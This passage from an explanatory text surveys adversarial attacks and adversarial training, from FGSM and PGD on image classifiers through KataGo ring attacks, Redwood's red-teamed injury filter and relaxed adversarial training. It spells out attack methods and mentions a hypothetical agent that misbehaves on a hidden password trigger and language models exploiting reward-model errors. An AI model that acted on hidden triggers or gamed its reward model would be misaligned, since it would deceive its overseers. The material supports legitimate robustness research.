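
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient's sign is +1 if brightening a pixel would raise the loss and −1 if darkening it would, so the fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, this method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

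For a linear model, this one step is the worst possible attack. A deep network's gradient changes along the way, so an attacker does better to take smaller steps and recalculate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version, projected gradient descent, the standard choice. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random picture in which every pixel is within ε of its original value.
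2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the final picture.

Researchers usually test this attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual ε is 8. With steps of 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 might begin the attack at 103, move to 105 and 107, and then stay at 108 because 109 is more than 8 from the original.

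No one can check every allowed picture, so the attack may miss one with a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of pictures. The attack ended at many different altered pictures, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme cases. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated pictures with higher losses could exist.

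### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training pictures, or some of them, with altered ones that keep the original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a single formula. Let S be the perturbation set, the collection of changes δ that an attacker may make to a picture, and let D be the distribution of pictures and labels. The aim is to find

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

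The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that most increases the loss on a given picture. E averages this worst-case loss over all pictures, and the outer minimum is the engineers' problem of choosing parameters that make the average as low as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change". If the worst-case loss for a picture is low enough, no change in S can make the network misclassify it, even one nobody has tried.

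One step of training starts with a batch of pictures, one of which might show a horse. The program freezes the network's parameters and runs the attack on each picture. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack took seven steps of size 2. The altered picture still looks like a horse, but the network may now assign "deer" a higher probability than "horse". The program keeps the label "horse", unfreezes the parameters and updates them as in ordinary training, with the altered pictures in place of the originals. It then discards the altered pictures. When the same horse picture comes up again, the program repeats the attack on the original with the network's current parameters.

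Training on adversarial examples might not lower the worst-case loss, because each parameter update also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst alteration still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

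They also found that a small network could learn to classify ordinary pictures well, but gave every picture the same answer when trained against the repeated attack. Separating the examples along with the whole box of altered pictures around each one requires a more complicated boundary than separating the examples alone. The pavement robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. A straight line can separate all eleven of its training examples, but no straight line can still do so once an attacker may change both readings by 0.2. The best line fails when the changes reach about 0.18.

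### Fresh examples and a fixed batch

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current version of the network as training proceeds. Engineers could instead make one batch, add it to the data and retrain, as they would with failures from a log, but those examples would exploit the weaknesses of the old version. Retraining moves the network's decision boundary, and an attacker faces the retrained network. The attack used in adversarial training supplies counterexamples as Angluin's teacher does, although it can miss a failure that exists.

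Mądry and colleagues point to earlier work that trained a network on adversarial examples made for other, similar networks. This training helped against attacks made the same way, but an attacker with access to the new network could still reliably fool it.

Fresh examples must also be varied and difficult enough. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit networks with random noise of the same size as their attack, and the error rate on attacked digits stayed between 86% and 91%. Training on fresh examples from the one-step attack reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step examples with a large ε, the network learned to recognise the narrow range of pictures this attack produces and had no resistance to the repeated attack.

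This problem persists in versions of the method that use less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast training recipe whose resistance to stronger attacks collapses in about half of runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network classified 50.45% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In the paper's comparison, only a method using a multi-step attack did better, and it took several times as much computation.

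The strength of the training attack matters for text as well. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tried to train spam classifiers of various sizes so that a strong attack on their input text succeeded less than 10% of the time. All 16 runs that used the strong attack in training reached this target, but no classifier of any size reached it when training used a weaker attack that relied on random changes.

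Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that training should not concentrate on the hardest examples. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how much loss they caused under attack. A network trained on the 10,000 hardest did little better than chance on attacked test pictures, however long the training lasted. Training on the 10,000 easiest avoided the decline in test performance that usually occurs late in training. The hardest pictures were atypical, and some were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Removing all of them was not the best policy either, so engineers have to limit how closely the network fits them.

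### Accuracy under attack since 2017

Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The 20-step result was a large improvement, because an ordinarily trained network usually gets almost nothing right under that kind of attack.

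The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks uniformly with AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of pictures correctly when they are unaltered and 0.0% under attack. The table gives the best result for selected years, all with ε = 8. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. The leaderboard did not list their network in April 2026.

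| Year | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Best leaderboard entry | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Best leaderboard entry | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Best leaderboard entry | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points in the first three years and by about 9 in the next five. Carlini calls the later period a plateau and counts more than 9,000 papers on the problem. Many of the gains came from training on more images, first additional real ones and then millions made by image generators. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still builds on that approach and calls it the state of the art.

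These scores are upper bounds, because a better attack can only lower them. One modified version of the 2024 network scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but a stronger attack reduced the score to 73.10%. Carlini describes a more extreme case, in which a defence published at a leading security conference appeared to make a classifier more accurate under its designers' own attack. He reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

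### What the method costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further the method could go with more computing power. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network also used 300 million artificial pictures and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, a huge amount for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes.

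They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants. Making the network larger shrinks the first term, and adding data shrinks the second, but neither affects E. According to the fit, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10^30 operations. That is a billion times the computation behind their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method or type of network would change the constants. Wu and colleagues did beat the 2024 score with a different type of network,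 but even there, training five times as long added only 2.8 points.

Larger models do better in some respects. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a spam classifier ten times as large needed only about 38% as many training examples to reach the target, though each round of training took more compute. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models under attacks that did not use their gradients, such as noise and masks. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and ten times the model size lowered it by 13.4%.

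Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 test in the table, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which scored 99.5%. For the ten most robust networks, the gap to the best ordinary network was 5.9 points. The average gap between robust and ordinary networks of similar design was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

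Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network made slightly fewer errors on ordinary digits after adversarial training (0.84%, down from 0.94%). Training methods often have a setting that trades accuracy on ordinary inputs for accuracy on adversarial ones, and Wu and colleagues found that raising it past a certain point made both worse. Part of the gap may come from poor training choices, but Bunzel found only two networks that beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

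Adversarial training reduces the failures an attacker can find but can make failures more likely in everyday use, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that all errors are equally bad and that an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. Mądry and colleagues' robust network then makes fewer errors than their ordinary one only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the pictures. The threshold is about 5% when Wu and colleagues' network is compared with the best ordinary one.

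### The choice of perturbation set

Someone must first write down S and supply a correct label for every picture it allows. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and each number can take up to 17 values, so one labelled photograph stands for as many as 10^3,780 labelled pictures, far more counterexamples than anyone could collect by hand. But training doesn't constrain how the network labels pictures outside these sets, and these pictures presumably include most of the noise images that Salvatore and colleagues' networks confidently called cats.

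No person checks the labels. Goodfellow and colleagues call the procedure a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The copied label is correct only if no change in the allowed set S alters what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues give a case where this condition fails. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Training would then present that grey picture as a cat, a ship and a truck, and no classifier could match all three labels.

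The usual limit is far smaller, but attacks within it can also make labels wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack and showed the altered versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can classify images. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. Some showed no clear object. Others convincingly showed an object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. With these pictures removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The panel was small and came from the research team, and the team's estimate that human accuracy is about 90% assumes that people would correctly classify every picture that the network did. But even this rough count shows that the benchmark treats some reasonable answers as failures. Preliminary results suggest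 that the attacks used in training also create such pictures, in which case the network learns from false labels.

S is also too narrow. A small sticker or a slight rotation changes some pixels by much more than 8, so both lie outside the set even if everyone still recognises the object. A smaller ε would remove some of the false labels but leave out more harmless changes, and a larger ε would do the opposite. No value of ε fixes both problems, because the largest pixel change is a poor measure of whether a picture still shows the same thing.

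Adversarial training doesn't require designers to list failures, but it does require them to specify a set S of changes that should leave the right answer the same. Even a mathematical proof that no change in S can fool a network would not cover changes outside S. For "do not hit a pedestrian", S would have to include changes of clothing, posture, lighting and distance, and exclude any change that removes the person from the road. Nobody knows how to write that as a limit on pixel values. Carlini considers image classification the easy case because its aim can be stated simply, as giving the altered picture its original label. He knows of no comparable formula for a rule such as "never give instructions for building a bomb", where the designers would first have to define which answers count as instructions.

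## Which failures remain after training on counterexamples

The most direct way to find out which failures remain is to retrain a system on the known ones and search again. Researchers have done this with a simulated car, a text filter and Go programs. If the second search finds nothing, either few failures remain or the search was too weak to find them. An artificial task from 2018 shows how misleading such a result can be.

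### No errors in ten million samples

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The spheres are in 500 dimensions, so each input is a list of 500 numbers. The label depends only on the distance from the centre, so the right answer is known for every input. One network, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors when tested on 10 million new points from each sphere.

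Next they ran a repeated gradient attack, much like the one used in adversarial training, but moved the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so it kept its correct label and was as valid an input as any other. This attack did find errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

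Errors can be this rare and this close because of the geometry of high dimensions, where nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Suppose that all of a network's errors form one cap around a pole. A cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so almost every point is near it. Any other arrangement of the same errors puts them closer still to a typical point. If μ is the share of errors and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

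Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top share μ of a bell curve. For μ = 1% and n = 500, this gives 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. A repair that removed 99.98% of the errors would thus only double the distance that an attacker has to cover.

In a simpler network from the same study, such errors can be traced to individual weights. The network computes a weighted sum of squares, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and classifies the input as inner sphere if the sum is below 1. This rule is correct everywhere only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each square is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average weight, and weights that are too high cancel those that are too low. At a point on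 the inner sphere that lies on a single axis, the sum equals that axis's weight, so a weight of 1.2 gives the wrong answer. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, although at least 325 of its 500 weights were outside that range.

When the same network trained on a constant supply of new points, all 500 weights ended up in the right range, and no errors remained anywhere. Training can therefore remove every error if the type of rule suits the task and there is enough data, but the repair may not last. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect set of weights and trained it further, errors returned within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while making the worst cases worse. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which needs only a modest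 amount of data for this task. It compares distances between points, which are about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one.

The limit on distance does not carry over directly to pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors that covered 1% of the data and lay 6.59 away on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so they could be moved much farther away without reducing their number. Adversarial training does this for CIFAR-10 pictures. The lesson about testing does carry over. A system can score perfectly on millions of random cases and still have an error close to nearly every one of them.

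### Blind spots in adversarial training

Adversarial training protects the region around each training picture, but new pictures may fall outside all of those regions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), using networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They measured how far each test picture was from its five nearest training pictures, using the network's internal features rather than raw pixels. Attacks succeeded more often on pictures that were further away. Overall, they succeeded on 9.7% of the handwritten digits and 37.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks had classified correctly.

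Zhang and colleagues then reduced the contrast of the digits by a fifth, so that black became dark grey and white became light grey. People could still read them easily, and the network still classified 98.4% correctly, but attacks succeeded on 94.85% of them. This comparison is a little unfair, because a change of a given size matters more in a fainter picture. When they also reduced the allowed change by a fifth, the success rate was 52.3%. When they brightened the picture as well, so that white stayed white and only the background turned grey, the success rate was 95.45% even under the stricter limit.

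They attribute these blind spots to distance from the training data. Their own measurements fit this poorly in the case of the digits, since the low-contrast digits were hardly any further from the training pictures than the originals. The published figures suggest a simpler cause. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), add the brightness of the background to the largest change that the attacker may make:

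| Brightest the attacker can make the background | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (original digits) | 9.7% |
| 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.51 | 99.95% |

The other success rates for digits follow the same order, as they would if the network had learned to ignore any pixel darker than about 0.3. Every training digit had a black background, and the training attack could change a pixel by at most 0.3. Such a cutoff would therefore have made the network nearly immune during training, but it would have been useless as soon as the background was slightly grey. If so, the network learned a defence that worked on its counterexamples because they happened to have black backgrounds.

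Adding grey backgrounds to the training data would probably fix this blind spot. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone could cover every blind spot in more complicated pictures, and they estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures already fell in one. Much of the later progress on CIFAR-10 came from training on millions of extra pictures, which fits their account.

### The car that still hit the cow

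A classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and its errors matter only if they make the whole system fail. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) studies this in automatic emergency braking. It proposes simulating the car twice, first with a detector that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. The detector's errors matter only in situations where the car is safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second, so the search for counterexamples can concentrate on those. For example, missing a nearby vehicle that has drifted over the centre line may cause a crash, while missing one far down the road has no effect.

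The researchers ran their retraining experiment in a driving simulator, where a car follows a fixed route and brakes when a small network detects a cow on the road. They trained the network on 800 of 1,000 road images, with and without cows, and it reached 95% accuracy on test images. They then searched for positions, orientations and colours of the cow that led to a collision. They added the misclassified test images to the training set and retrained the network with each of two loss functions. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images. Neither prevented a collision when the cow was in one of the difficult configurations, but the car hit it at a lower speed because the retrained network recognised it sooner.

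Earlier detection can lower the speed of a collision, an improvement that a count of collisions would miss. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. If it detects a cow 6 metres ahead, it hits the cow at 11.6 metres per second. Doubling the detection distance to 12 metres lowers the impact speed to 6.7 metres per second, but the car still hits the cow. Accuracy on separate images does not show this improvement either, because it does not measure whether the car detects the cow early enough to stop.

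This was a small, preliminary study. If the test images were the 200 held out from training, 95% accuracy means the repair relied on only about ten counterexamples. The team also tried a loss function that tolerates mistakes made with low confidence. In one version, accuracy on the counterexamples rose to 89%, but accuracy on the original test images was 50%, no better than chance. That network probably just came to favour one answer, which was right for most of the counterexamples.

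Later driving models are much more capable, but their performance on images still differs from their performance when driving. For example, AutoVLA planned better after its first training but collided more often when it drove.

### Twice as long to find a failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted a system that could continue a story by one sentence without ever injuring a character. One language model wrote the sentences, and a second, trained as a classifier, blocked those it judged injurious. A failure was an injurious sentence the classifier let through.

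The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction. Contractors then tried to write injuries that it would miss, and the team retrained it in three rounds on the resulting examples. The first round added 1,492 examples written by hand, and the second added 12,514 machine-made paraphrases of them. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a passage and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. Each new version trained on the same total number of passages, so any improvement came from the kind of examples, not their number.

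| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious passages missed in an ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier improved by a factor of two on the attacker's measure. It showed no visible change on the measure of ordinary use, but with only two misses to begin with, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. Misses were rare in large part because the threshold was very strict. The final system blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than a 0.18% chance of being injurious, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. These rejections did little harm in this task because the first model could always write another sentence.

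Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement too positive. A member of the team had since used the tool for about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned the counterexamples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-made examples as harmless, though most such examples were injurious. The doubled search time presumably came from small shifts among very low scores.

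Redwood Research gives several possible reasons. The model had only about 300 million parameters. The contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a passing remark implying that someone's throat was cut the day before, so the classifier trained on few blatant injuries. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. The team concluded that their mistakes in execution made the project weak evidence against adversarial training in general. A current language model would very likely catch the exploding eyes, but that passage was tailored to one old classifier. A fair test of a newer model would need attacks tailored to that model.

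### Go programs that keep losing in the same way

Go avoids several of these problems. The rules determine who has won, so no one has to label anything, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Even so, Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a weak program could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. Amateurs can beat the attacking program and can learn both the attack and the defence against it.

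Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new attackers against each repaired program. KataGo's developer had made the first repair. From December 2022, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games against itself started from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the program against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest program. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

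Of the first two programs, KataGo never lost to the original attacker again, and the program from the nine rounds beat every attacker it had trained against in nearly all games. New attackers did much better. The table gives their results, with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, the project's own summary, where the paper gives none. A "visit" is one step of the search the program makes before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

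| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Tenth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
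| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking one back. This was a new kind of failure. All the other attacks in the table are versions of the ring that differ in its size or in the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player. The developer added positions from the gift attack and one of the new ring attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May version still lost to a larger ring.

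The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once the program could search 4,096 visits per move, and the attack on the May 2024 version was less reliable than the original attack had been against the unrepaired program. But the gift attack took only 6% of the computation used to train its victim, and the separately trained ring attack took less than 5%.

The vision transformer lost as well, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training procedure that all these programs share, in which a program plays only against itself. Its opponent then misjudges rings in the same way and never exploits the mistake.

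### Thirty failed runs that helped

The most encouraging result comes from robots in ordinary use, where no one is trying to make them fail. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that controls a robot's arms using camera images and a written instruction. They recorded its successful and failed runs on four simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. A failed run shows that something went wrong but not what the robot should have done instead.

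Their method therefore uses successes and failures for different purposes. The original model stays fixed, and a small added module can adjust the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, just before they determine the next movement. The module learns from successful demonstrations which adjustments lead to useful movements. From failed runs, it learns when to intervene and how to steer the activations towards those seen in successful runs. The module can also do nothing, and training favours this option while a run is going well.

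Training with no failed runs gave an average success rate of 49.25%. The rate rose to 53% with 10 failed runs per task, 58.5% with 30 and 60.5% with 50. The gain of 9.25 percentage points from using 30 failures is 37 more successes in 400 test runs, which is unlikely to be luck. The gain from 30 to 50 failures is only eight more successes, which could be luck. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, reached 55.75% on the same tasks but needed 12,800 new runs.

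The repair also helped in scenes that the recorded failures did not include. With unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and clutter, the original model succeeded in 28% of runs and the repaired one in 37.5%. Retraining the whole model on successful demonstrations alone gave 32.75%, so about half of the gain may not depend on failures. On three tasks with real robot arms, successes rose from 37 to 52 in 90 trials. These trials are an important check because the simulated results may be slightly inflated. The team chose the settings that worked best on the same simulated tasks, then used them unchanged on the real robots.

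About 40% of the simulated runs still failed after the repair. Yu and colleagues didn't look for the worst starting positions, so their result shows that the repaired model fails less often, but not how easily someone could make it fail.

### Attacking activations instead of inputs

Perhaps the attacks used in training are too narrow. Tseng and colleagues suggest two previously proposed ways to widen them. The first is latent adversarial training, which alters a network's activations instead of its input. The early part of a network, h, turns an input x into activations, and the late part, g, turns those activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a small change δ that makes g(h(x + δ)) wrong, while the latent version searches for one that makes g(h(x) + δ) wrong and trains the network to give the right answer anyway.

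Training against changes to a model's activations is appealing because many different inputs can cause the same internal mistake. A person half hidden by a van and a person in a bear costume might both produce activations that are too weak in the direction that represents "person". A single change to the activations can imitate both, even if nobody has thought of the costume. Casper and colleagues tested this method on image classification, text classification and text generation in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). It usually protected better against kinds of attack absent from training than training against attacks on inputs did, and usually performed better on ordinary data.

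Latent training cannot restore information that the early part of the network has discarded. Suppose the pavement robot's early part passes on only the height of an object. The running dog at (3, 9) and the piece of litter at (3, 3) both become 3, so the later part cannot distinguish them. Latent training on the litter would make this worse, because it would teach the robot to drive on for every value near 3. Tseng and colleagues think that Go programs similarly fail to represent ring shapes as a feature at all. Latent attacks on the later layers would not supply the missing feature, although attacks on earlier layers might.

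Yu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell from the robot model's activations whether a run had started to go wrong. It scored 74% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Using the camera features instead gave 73%, and using the planned movements gave 62%. The activations therefore carry a useful but incomplete signal of failure, and barely more of it than the camera features do.

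Latent training also needs a limit on δ, and choosing one involves the same trade-off between false labels and missed cases as for pixels. The limit may also allow changes that no possible input could produce, and training the network to resist those would reduce its accuracy needlessly.

### Describing inputs instead of producing them

Some failures are hard to trigger even for someone who knows about them. For example, a software agent might behave well unless a message contains the password to a certain bank account. During training, an attacker who doesn't know the password cannot write such a message, so ordinary adversarial training never corrects the failure. The attacker can still describe the trigger as "any message that contains the password".

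Paul Christiano proposed letting the adversary give descriptions like this, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The adversary describes a class of inputs, and an overseer estimates how likely the system is to misbehave on a member of that class. Training can then penalise the system in proportion to this estimate, perhaps multiplied by the probability that such an input will occur. The method is a relaxation in the mathematical sense because it makes the adversary's task easier. A system that withstands an adversary who only has to describe a failure should also withstand one who has to produce it.

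All of the difficulty is left to the overseer, who has to predict what the system would do without running it. This is easy for Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network. An adversary could name the class "points on the inner sphere that lie along axis 17", and the overseer would only have to check whether the weight for that axis exceeds 1. By checking all 500 weights, one for each axis, the overseer could find every kind of failure that 20 million random samples missed. The deeper network trained on the same spheres has no such list of weights, and its errors were found only by searching for actual points.

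For the injury filter, an adversary could easily describe "sentences that mention a death in passing", but to find out whether the filter misses them, someone would probably write a few hundred and test them. Language models now make that easy, and it is a good way to widen the range of counterexamples, but this is still ordinary adversarial training and would not uncover the password. After the injury project, Redwood Research listed as an open question whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works. The answer depends largely on how well people can learn to read a network's internal workings.

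### When a repair spreads

Most of the failures that remained after these repairs had existed before them. Ziegler and colleagues tried the attacks written for their final classifier on the earlier versions and found that they worked nearly as well. Retraining had therefore left these weaknesses in place but, unlike the patch to the pavement robot, had created few new ones. The Go programs show the same pattern, since each new attacker could usually beat the earlier versions too. Repairs tend to hold for the cases that engineers train on, but it is doubtful how far they extend to other cases.

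Corrections extend to more cases when the system already represents what the failures have in common. The robot model's activations partly distinguished runs that were going wrong from those that were not, so a small module could use that distinction in scenes it had never encountered. A human Go player who understands that a ring of stones can be captured applies this to rings of any size. The Go programs had no such concept and learned the variants more or less one at a time. Before relying on a repair, engineers can leave one variant of a failure out of training and check whether training on the others fixes it.

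Success also depends on how precisely the label identifies the mistake. In one comparison, Yu and colleagues marked every moment of a failed run as part of a failure. Success fell from 49.5% for the original model to 40.75%, presumably because most movements in a failed run are good. When they marked only the part after the run started to go wrong, success was 46%, still lower than for the original model. The same labels raised success to 60.5% in the full method, which used them to decide when to intervene and took the movements themselves from successful demonstrations.

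Counterexamples must vary in every way that future cases will. The handwritten digits did not meet this condition, because their background was always black. The examples from Redwood's contractors did not meet it either. The contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so their examples stayed close to the border between injury and no injury. A team that wants to remove the worst failures has to ask for those specifically, even if milder ones are quicker to find.

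When someone is looking for failures, how far the repair can go depends on how hard it is to find the next one. Engineers can automate attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures and repeat them millions of times as the network changes. Redwood needed people to write and check each example, and updated its classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Because fixing a known attack took relatively little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. They stopped after nine, and an outsider needed only one new attack to beat the program.

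## Training language models on examples of bad conduct

Someone has to judge whether a language model has behaved well, because no rules settle it the way the rules of Go settle who has won. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including plenty by people who were rude, dishonest or worse. This training alone doesn't teach it to prefer one kind of conduct to another. Developers try to teach that preference in later training, and much of the data they use is examples of what the model should not do.

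### Refusals, preferences and penalties

The simplest method pairs a request with a refusal. A developer picks a request that the model should turn down, writes the reply it should give, and trains the model to make that reply more probable, word by word. If x is the request and w₁ to wₖ are the words of the refusal, the loss is

−Σ log p(wᵢ | x, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A training example identifies one forbidden request and provides something to say instead, but it leaves open which feature of the request matters. A refusal to help someone secretly read a partner's messages fits both the rule "do not help people spy on each other" and the rule "do not discuss phones". *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restricting what models can do, adds that developers have to recognise a bad behaviour, which can be difficult, before they can demonstrate an alternative to it.

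Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one of which a rater has preferred. Developers usually train a second model on these pairs, a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its loss is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the reward model puts the chance that a rater prefers a at 82%, and the loss is about 0.20. The language model then practises on new requests, and the reward model scores its answers in place of a person.

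Preferences can express degrees that a refusal cannot, since a rater can rank a polite refusal above a curt one. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A pair therefore doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both are manipulative, training still favours the less manipulative one. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the reward model may misjudge situations unlike those the raters saw, and that the language model may learn to exploit these mistakes.

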